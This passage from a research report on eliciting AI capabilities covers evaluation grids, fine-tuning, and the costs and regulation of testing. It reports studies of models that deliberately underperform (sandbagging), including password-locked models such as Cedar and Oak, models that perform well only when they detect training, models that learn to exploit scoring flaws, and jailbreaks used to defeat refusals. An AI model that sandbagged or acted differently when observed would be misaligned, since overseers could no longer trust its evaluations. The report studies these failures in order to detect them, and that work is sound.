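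With feedback, a score measures whether the model can find an answer when something else checks its guesses, which is a weaker skill than knowing the answer. A model that knows nothing will get a four-option multiple-choice question right by its fourth guess if it never repeats one. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

Removing the feedback only partly solves the problem, because the curve still counts a task as solved if any of the answers was right. A user who doesn't know the solution would have to pick out the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also scored the runs without feedback by the first or last answer alone. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change. In a small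 pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The score a tester needs depends on whether the real task provides feedback. The payroll break-in does, because a stolen password either opens the database or doesn't, and the attacker can keep guessing until the firm notices. A novice who asks a model for help with making a biological weapon can't check the advice as easily, so a test that corrected the model after every answer would overstate how much it could help the novice. Runs with and without feedback measure different things and belong in separate grids.

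### When every run succeeds

Testing more configurations would add little to the results that AISI published in December 2026, described at the start of the report. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the simulated network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

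Between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI ran its tests on a preliminary version, under conditions that favoured the attacker. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The result is hard to dispute under those conditions. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. If AISI had added weaker prompts or smaller budgets, some configurations would have scored lower, but the model would still have broken in. The median across those configurations could even mislead a reader into thinking that the model was only moderately capable. Active defenders, working safeguards or a corrected setup could well change the outcome, but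 AISI would need a new test for each because each would change the question being tested.

The two models still differ in the budget they need. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run at $168, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 50% and GPT-6 Astra less, assuming the runs had otherwise gone the same way. The models' scores of 100% don't show this difference, but AISI could plot it from the cost of each run without further testing.

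A grid of configurations would be more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, because the model might have succeeded with another prompt, scaffold or token budget.

With the newer models, elicitation can also make a bigger difference on harder tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none at the highest level, Elite, so a tester with money for more configurations should spend it there.

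## Fine-tuning runs and capabilities that prompts do not reveal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, while changes to the prompt, scaffold or token budget do not. Each fine-tuning run in a grid of configurations therefore tests a slightly different model. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights or a training interface, and an outside tester may have neither.

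Fine-tuning can also be configured in many ways. The tester has to choose the training examples, the number of passes through them, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the random seed. Three sets of examples, two training lengths, two learning rates and three seeds make 36 fine-tuned models, before any prompts are varied. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a developer can test many capabilities by prompting one "helpful-only" model (a version that doesn't refuse), but has to fine-tune separately for each capability.

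These are good reasons to leave fine-tuning out of a grid. To see what such a grid misses, researchers have built models with known abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, while a tester who doesn't know the password would see only the score without it. Researchers can then measure how much of that gap an elicitation method closes without the password.

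The experiment depends on a distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary.

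The four main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code and answering MMLU questions. On the first three, which need long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

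Training on poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below their own level with the password, however many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the performance on some tasks, but only when the locked model already got some answers right. On maths, models locked to imitate a very weak model rarely produced correct answers that could be rewarded.

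### Comparing ways to unlock a model

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation techniques on locked models. Circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing, made some of the locks harder to get past. Fine-tuning was the most reliable technique and the only one that worked on code generation. Prompting techniques, such as adding solved examples, had some success on multiple-choice questions. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal signals while it runs, failed.

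Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, overturned part of that last result. They found a direction *v* in the model's internal state *h* that separates locked from honest behaviour. Instead of pushing the state along that direction, they set its position there to *t*, the value it has when the model answers honestly:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*.

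In one small model, the position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the position moved from the locked value toward the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low and then rose steeply around +31, 61% of the way across. A weak push stops short of that point, as does resetting the position to zero.

| Method | Tested on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | Eleven locked models | 94% to 101% |
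| Fine-tuning | The same eleven | About the same as grafting |
| Random noise | The same eleven | Failed on every model |
| Resetting the position to zero | Three of these models | 26%, 34% and 93% |
| Reference-grafting | Three models released with *The Elicitation Game* | 99%, 94% and 44% |
| Reference-grafting | A circuit-broken model | None |

Grafting is less useful to an outside tester than these figures suggest. To find the honest position in password-locked models, Le and colleagues recorded the model's internal state with the password in the prompt, which a tester facing an unknown lock doesn't have. Le and colleagues mention that a few honest examples could replace the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted approach.

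### Many prompts, one wrong answer

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tried this out. One team built five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify those two. One of them, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family unless the prompt contained a password.

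The testers tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar's scores rose less under these prompts than those of some honest models. The testers said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They then got permission to train the models. After fine-tuning on a single correct transcript from the task being tested, Cedar scored higher than it did with its password.

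A specification curve of Cedar's scores under the different prompts would have been low and fairly flat. Suppose a tester runs the payroll task and others like it with 40 combinations of prompts and scaffolds, which all score between 18% and 24%, and with one fine-tuned configuration, which scores 60%. If the capability threshold is 40%, only the fine-tuned configuration exceeds it. The other 40 all leave the lock in place, so their narrow spread doesn't prove that the tester has found the model's limit, and another 40 prompts would only make that wrong conclusion look better supported.

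Fine-tuning on the wrong data can also fail to reveal a capability. Taylor and colleagues also trained Cedar and the other underperforming model, Oak, to comply with harmful requests. This didn't raise their scores, and it lowered most of them. Oak held back only on hacking challenges, and fine-tuning it on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score. A grid with a cell labelled "fine-tuned" could therefore have failed to show that either model was underperforming, so the label has to specify the training data.

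Nobody knows how well these results carry over to models that underperform without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. But they also built Cedar specifically to withstand prompting, and they think current models without such training would probably reveal, at least sometimes, that they were underperforming.

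Fine-tuning also becomes harder when nobody can supply correct demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested fine-tuning on maths, science and coding problems with supervisors weaker than the model. Training on demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden performance. According to a summary from MATS, a research fellowship programme, neither step was reliable alone, because demonstrations fell short when the supervisor was much weaker and reinforcement learning mostly taught models to exploit flaws in the scoring. The combination also failed if the model could tell training from deployment, because it could then perform well in training and underperform again afterwards. The Decoder points out that the tasks were short, single-step problems, unlike a network break-in. Given these limits, even a fine-tuned score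 is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, and the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars fine-tuned it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

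"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares the original gpt-oss model with a version trained not to refuse and with versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It also tests the effects of web browsing, a different scaffold, and repeated attempts. The comparison models are o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, and three open models from other developers.

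Fine-tuning made a large difference on some biology tests. The original model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it always refused, but after fine-tuning it beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Prompts might have revealed some of this ability, since the researchers got past other models' refusals with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and repeated sampling. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three.

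Fine-tuning changed little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Three other methods added at most four percentage points, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it had hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't significantly advance them.

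That comparison was cautious because it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, and the other open models would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. However, the tests may have underestimated whether gpt-oss could reach "High". Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small training sets and simple scaffolds may have kept them from reaching the model's maximum. They published results for several versions but did not declare a grid, so the study is closer to open-ended tuning. Readers can still use the intermediate scores to see how much removing refusals contributed.

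METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. Among other things, METR recommended reporting which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability, and publishing clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the thresholds stayed the same after the results came in. As a compromise, METR suggested giving external reviewers the thresholds before each evaluation. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication and had one reference removed.

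### Teaching an ability or revealing it

A developer can object that a high score after fine-tuning reflects what the training taught the model. The type of training doesn't settle whether that is so. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does.

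Both effects may have occurred in the contest between the two teams. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, while giving it the password raised the score by only 13. The other 22 points could come from a new skill, or from an old one that the password didn't fully bring out. In noughts and crosses, training brought most models close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning game from the demonstration. The testers also chose the stage of training that scored highest on the test, which lets luck inflate the result. Testing on held-out tasks would correct for this, and varying the opponent's moves would expose any copying.

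Another control is to give the same training to a model that isn't underperforming on purpose. One such model in the contest gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions from a single demonstration, so a gain of that size in a suspect model is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which the locked models already imitated. The locked models could learn almost nothing from these answers, yet their scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training can evidently unlock some of a model's capability without adding knowledge, but this effect explains only a small part of the gains from good demonstrations.

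Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from its training data. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the answer costs −log₂ *p* bits. A guess among four options costs 2 bits, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of the *i*-th training answer just before the model trains on it, *n* the number of training answers, and *L* the average cost of a new answer after training. The excess description length is then

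EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *n* × *L*.

Two hypothetical models train on 100 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer, and end with an average loss of 0.2 bits. The first model guesses on two questions and then answers the rest at 0.2 bits each. Its total is 2 × 2 + 98 × 0.2 = 23.6 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 3.6. The second model improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.2, for a total of 110 bits and an EDL of 90. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it.

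*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can hold little new knowledge. A tester could add a lightly trained version of the model to the grid of test configurations and check whether the score jumps.

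EDL has no universal cut-off and depends on the training settings, so a tester would have to publish those settings too. Donoway and colleagues also show that a model can improve quickly early in training by learning the answer format, such as replying with a single letter.

Whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had can matter more or less, depending on whether attackers can fine-tune the model. If they can, a threshold should count abilities that they could afford to train into it. Otherwise, the concern is abilities the model already has, which could appear under a prompt nobody tested. A developer that reports fine-tuned scores should therefore separate the results of fine-tuning to remove refusals from those of fine-tuning on the task, and report every seed.

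## What a full grid costs and how to run less of it

Adding two fine-tuned versions of a model to an elicitation grid triples the number of runs. An AI tester has to run the model again for every new configuration, whereas psychologists can reanalyse old data with little extra work.

In a hypothetical example, a tester wants to run 70 hacking tasks like the payroll break-in with every combination of five prompts, four scaffolds, two temperatures and three checkpoints. The checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights, are the original, one fine-tuned not to refuse, and one fine-tuned on solved hacking exercises. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 120 configurations. Token budget doesn't add to this number because a long run also gives the score at every smaller budget. With five runs per task, the fixed protocol's single configuration takes 350 runs and the full grid takes 42,000.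 At $10 a run, the fixed protocol costs $3,500 and the grid costs $420,000, not counting the fine-tuning.

### What testers have paid

The assumed $10 matches the average that AISI paid for runs of up to 50 million tokens on its hacking tasks. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Both sets of figures come from older models, and costs now vary greatly with the task and the model.

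The cost of a single attempt at a task varies widely between tests. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 555 tasks in simulated business software, and one pass through all of them cost $191 with Claude Opus 5 and $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run alone cost about $50, according to Thesis9, and the median successful run cost $168.

| Kind of run | Cost per run | One configuration (350 runs) | Full grid (42,000 runs) |
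|---|---|---|---|
| Business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.03 | $10 | $1,200 |
| Business software, Claude Opus 5 | $0.34 | $120 | $14,500 |
| AISI's hacking tasks, older models | $10 | $3,500 | $420,000 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | $58,800 | $7.1 million |

A different scaffold can also change the price. Research & Development World reports that testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, cost $26,098 in the standard setup and $18,817 with OpenAI's software for managing the model's context. Even at the lower price, testing 120 configurations would cost more than $2 million.

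In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the academic researchers could afford many models and tasks but few configurations. As Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the leaderboard covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of model and scaffold only once.

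Kapoor and colleagues also skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because they expected it to cost about $20,000. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in a scaffold called BrowserUse and GPT-5 cost $171 in one called SeeAct, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Dropping BrowserUse to save money would have favoured OpenAI, because its models did better in SeeAct while Claude models did better in BrowserUse.

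Starace had to cut costs even though the grid had only 15 combinations of model and scaffold. Pilot runs showed that reasoning raised costs unpredictably, so Starace ran the study with reasoning off. The prepaid credit for Claude models still ran out twice, and Anthropic's service rejected 1,446 requests before Starace could resume.

Published costs can be wrong or out of date, so they are worth checking before using them to set a budget. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its token logs. Most of the published figures were about right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted stored text twice. Others were five times the current cost because OpenAI had since cut the price of its o3 model.

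### Changing one choice at a time

The simplest way to save money is to start from one baseline configuration and change one choice at a time. This requires the baseline plus four other prompts, three other scaffolds, one other temperature and two other checkpoints, for a total of 11 configurations. They take 3,850 runs and cost $38,500.

This design misses interactions. Consider part of the grid, with two prompts, two scaffolds and two temperatures, and suppose the model does well only with the long prompt and the elaborate scaffold together. The table shows which of these cells two smaller designs would test.

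| Prompt | Scaffold | Temperature | True score | One at a time | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | bare | low | 20% | ● | |
| short | bare | high | 20% | ● | ● |
| long | bare | low | 20% | ● | ● |
| long | bare | high | 20% | | |
| short | elaborate | low | 20% | ● | ● |
| short | elaborate | high | 20% | | |
| long | elaborate | low | 60% | | |
| long | elaborate | high | 60% | | ● |

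Changing one choice at a time gives four scores of 20%, so the tester would conclude that the model is weak and that none of the choices affects its score.

### Testing a fraction of the grid

The last column shows a fractional factorial design, which tests a subset of the combinations chosen to keep the options balanced. It also has four cells, but each pairing of options from two different choices appears exactly once, so it includes the long prompt with the elaborate scaffold and reveals the 60% result.

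But the fraction can mislead the tester about the cause. The two high-temperature cells average 40% and the two low-temperature cells average 20%, so temperature seems to add 20 points, although it has no effect. In this design, the effect of temperature is confounded with the interaction between prompt and scaffold, so the tester can't tell from the four scores which one caused the difference. To find out, the tester can run a fifth cell with the long prompt, the elaborate scaffold and a low temperature.

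In the full example, 20 configurations are enough to include every pairing of options at least once. Fewer would not be, because five prompts and four scaffolds already make 20 pairs. These 20 configurations take 7,000 runs and cost $70,000. Measuring every pairwise interaction separately requires at least 46 configurations and 16,100 runs, because the tester has to estimate one baseline score, ten effects of single options and 35 interactions. This minimum assumes there are no interactions among three or more choices.

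Statisticians have begun adapting these designs to prompts. *TCARD* (2026) considers 15 optional instructions, such as giving the model a role or asking it to check its work, with exactly three in each prompt. Its design tests 21 of the 455 possible prompts. With 200 maths problems per prompt, that takes 4,200 answers instead of 91,000.

If the grid is small and the answers are short, there is no need to run only a fraction of the combinations. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tests all 16 combinations of two prompts, two reasoning modes and four temperatures. Each combination answered 39 maths problems once, for a total of 624 responses.

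### Drawing cells at random

A tester can also draw 20 of the 120 configurations at random, which costs the same $70,000. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the grid's average score and of the share of configurations that score above a threshold. It also prevents the tester from quietly choosing weak configurations, as long as someone else makes the draw or the tester registers the random seed before knowing which ones it selects.

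Sampling is a poor way to find the maximum. The sample has a 17% chance of including the best configuration and a 67% chance of including at least one of the best six. If only one combination of prompt, scaffold and checkpoint gets the model past the threshold, it occupies two cells (one for each temperature), and the sample will miss both about 69% of the time.

### Fewer runs in every cell

The tester can also keep all 120 configurations and run each task once instead of five times, which cuts the total to 8,400 runs and the cost to $84,000. At a true success rate of 30%, the standard error of each score is then about 5.5 percentage points. Five runs per task could lower it to 2.4, but only if the tasks are all equally hard. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the extra runs don't reduce the error, and the tester would need more tasks of the same kind to get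 a more precise estimate.

Single runs can't separate configurations with similar scores. Suppose two configurations attempt the same tasks and get different results on *m* of them, with the same configuration succeeding each time. The probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^*m*, which first falls below 5% at *m* = 6. The smallest gap this standard test can detect is therefore six divided by the number of tasks, as Srinivasan and Menzies point out. With 70 tasks, that is 8.6 percentage points. Real configurations usually disagree in both directions, so they need a larger gap.

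Pooling results across prompts, as PromptEval does, can save more runs if its assumptions hold for agents. Dropping tasks is riskier. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The smaller tests still ranked agents in nearly the same order, but they predicted scores on the full test much less well, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Whether an agent crosses a capability threshold depends on its score rather than its rank, and the discarded tasks include the hardest ones, which may matter most for a dangerous capability.

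### Successive halving

Successive halving tests every configuration a little, drops the weakest and spends more on the rest. The name is loose, since a tester can drop more than half in each round. In the example, it could go like this:

1. Run all 120 configurations once on ten tasks (1,200 runs).
2. Run the best 30 once on 30 tasks (900 runs).
3. Run the best eight five times on all 70 tasks (2,800 runs).

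The total is 4,900 runs, or $49,000, about an eighth of the cost of the full grid.

The method became popular for training neural networks, where a bad configuration can often be identified early. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a researcher starts training 81 networks, keeps the best third after each round and trains those three times as long. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) notes that an agent's result, by contrast, appears only after a complete run. The tester therefore has to cut costs by using fewer tasks, because stopping runs early would discard configurations that succeed late.

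Srinivasan and Menzies tested halving on the leaderboard's stored results for 34 agents and 48 software tasks, which had cost about $5,400 to produce. 80% of the time, halving chose an agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, for $354. With a quarter of the full budget, it found the exact best agent 60.5% of the time, and its choices were on average 1.4 percentage points worse than the best. That loss is small for a tester who wants to know roughly how high the score can go.

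A live test would probably save less. The simulation assumed that the tester knew the cost of each run in advance, and under that assumption halving was the cheapest method, or tied for cheapest, on all seven benchmarks. Without that knowledge, it was cheapest on four. Those 34 agents also used different models, so they may be easier to tell apart than 120 configurations of one model.

Halving provides little information about the configurations it drops. A configuration that solved two of its ten tasks has a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%, so the tester can't claim that its true success rate is below a 40% threshold. Halving can also drop a strong configuration early. Suppose one configuration has a true success rate of 50% and the other 119 have 30%. If their results are independent and the tester breaks ties at random, the best configuration has more than a one-in-four chance of being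 dropped at the first cut.

Using the same ten tasks for every configuration reduces this risk. If σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of two configurations' results across tasks, σ₁₂ is their covariance and *k* is the number of tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / *k*.

When each configuration gets separately drawn tasks, the covariance term disappears, and the comparison gets noisier if the configurations tend to succeed on the same tasks. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared scaffolds that differed by at most three points, using 60 of 300 questions for each. They ranked 73% of the pairs correctly with a shared set of informative questions, compared with 63% when each scaffold got its own random questions.

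Halving also brings back adaptive choice, because early results decide which configurations get a full test. A tester can remove any discretion by registering the number of survivors, the order of the tasks and the rule for ties. But the finalists will still have been lucky on average in the first rounds, and the final score in the example includes those tasks. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the chosen scaffolds on separate questions. Here, the tester could use 30 tasks for elimination and score the finalists only on the other 40.

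A software fault does more damage in this design than in a full grid. If broken web requests count as failures, as they do in Starace's main analysis, a good scaffold can be cut before anyone reads the logs. The tester should therefore read the failed transcripts before each cut.

| Design | Configurations | Runs | Cost at $10 a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | 1 | 350 | $3,500 | Nothing about other configurations |
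| One choice at a time | 11 | 3,850 | $38,500 | Misses interactions |
| Successive halving | 120, then 30, then 8 | 4,900 | $49,000 | Wide intervals for dropped cells |
| Fraction with every pairing | 20 | 7,000 | $70,000 | Confuses some effects with interactions |
| Random sample | 20 | 7,000 | $70,000 | Will probably miss the best cell |
| Full grid, one run per task | 120 | 8,400 | $84,000 | Can't separate similar scores |
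| Full grid, five runs per task | 120 | 42,000 | $420,000 | Cost |

### Staff time and release dates

Reviewing the failed runs also takes time. If 70% of the runs in the full grid fail, there are 29,400 failed transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them would take 2,450 hours, more than a year of one person's work. A single configuration would leave 245, which someone could read in about 20 hours. Kapoor and colleagues had language models search 1,634 transcripts for known kinds of failure and checked a sample by hand. In a similar search of another benchmark's logs, they found a serious fault: a scaffold's built-in examples came from the benchmark itself. By then they had already paid for the runs. A short trial of each scaffold, with someone reading the logs, would take little effort and could catch such a fault before the full run.

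Each scaffold also takes time to prepare. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less tuning for the others. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software.

More machines shorten the testing itself. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut testing time from weeks to hours. But if every run took 15.4 hours, the median for successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a grid of 42,000 runs would take 54 days even with 500 runs going at once. Halving would take about a week, because each round can start only after the previous one ends.

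A developer may have to decide on a release before the full grid is finished, and may not need the full grid to decide. Before Astra's release, while still testing the model, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Once a model is clearly over a threshold in one configuration, testing more configurations can't reverse that result. Testers who are short on time should run the most promising configurations first, and run the rest only if the model has stayed below the threshold.

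### Breadth or depth

Whether to spend on more configurations or on better ones depends on what the tester wants to know. For ranking models, breadth has strong support. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs to see what makes a ranking reliable. They use the same generalizability coefficient as Gringras but split its error into three parts. For a ranking based on *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability is

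*R* = *M* / (*M* + *A*/*t* + *B*/*s* + *C*/(*ts*)).

*M* is the variance between the models' underlying abilities. *A* measures how much the models' relative performance varies from task to task, *B* measures how much it varies between scaffolds, and *C* is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *t* but does not change *B*/*s*.

Suppose *M* = 1, *A* = 4, *B* = 1 and *C* = 8. With one scaffold and 72 tasks, the reliability is 0.46, and even unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Spreading the same 72 runs over four scaffolds with 18 tasks each raises it to 0.63. In the leaderboard's data, unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.10 to the reliability on any benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading tasks more evenly across the nine benchmarks would rank models about as reliably for $19,000 as the full set did for more than $47,000. $8,144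 would be enough for a lower but still useful level of reliability.

These savings apply to rankings. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. For a capability threshold, the highest score matters most, and testing many configurations will find it only if a strong one is among them. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and in 11 of 12 on another. A grid of four general-purpose scaffolds could miss that gain no matter how many prompts it included.

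Tuning is also cheap compared with a full grid. If an engineer costs $5,000 a week, the $416,500 difference between the grid and the fixed protocol would pay for more than 80 weeks of work. Most of the 120 cells are probably worth less than a few weeks spent fixing the best one.

A tester who knows little about a new model could start by trying many configurations, then work on improving a few. The 20 configurations that cover every pairing, run once on 30 tasks, cost $6,000. For another $25,000, an engineer could spend three weeks and 1,000 more runs on the same tasks fixing the failures of the three most promising configurations, with different scaffolds. Five runs of each on the 40 held-out tasks would cost $6,000 more. The total of $37,000 is less than the cost of successive halving, and the tester can still publish the scores of all 20 original configurations.

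Outsiders can't easily tell whether an engineer tried hard at open-ended tuning. A developer that would benefit from a low score should therefore spend part of the money on configurations its critics have nominated, even if that leaves less for its own tuning.

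## How a regulator could read a distribution of scores

A developer that tests its model in 120 configurations can give a regulator 120 scores, but the regulator still has to make a single decision, such as whether the model needs extra safeguards before release. Current rules in Europe and the United States don't specify how to base that decision on the scores, and they differ in how many of the scores the regulator would see.

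### What developers have to report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the most detailed commitments on elicitation. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led its drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, get access to models and recall them.

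Companies that sign the chapter commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adjusting the computation, scaffold, tools and prompts, and by fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation must at least match what likely misusers of the model could achieve. They must also test the model with the kinds of scaffolds and tools they expect it to have in real use.

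Before release, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, explain how testers elicited the model's capabilities and compare its scores across settings. A company that had tested a grid of configurations would therefore have to report every relevant result. But signatories don't have to test a grid, and they make the first judgement about which results are relevant. The public sees less, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

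California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves much more to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they set capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They choose how to elicit the model's capabilities and whether to report one score or many. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

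NIST, the US government's standards agency, is writing voluntary guidelines, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's statement in the draft that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and it discusses sensitivity analyses, which show how much a score changes when a setting does. The Princeton researchers asked for more, including several runs of every task and a report of how performance changes when testers reword the instructions or introduce technical faults.

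The International Network, whose guidance builds on the NIST draft, suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk. For a dangerous capability, the worst case is the highest score. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

None of these texts requires a developer to reduce its results to one figure or to run a declared grid. The EU chapter comes closest to a spread, since it combines a best effort with a disclosed method and all relevant results. California requires a summary in whatever form the developer chooses, and NIST's draft is mainly about disclosing the method.

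### What readers learn today

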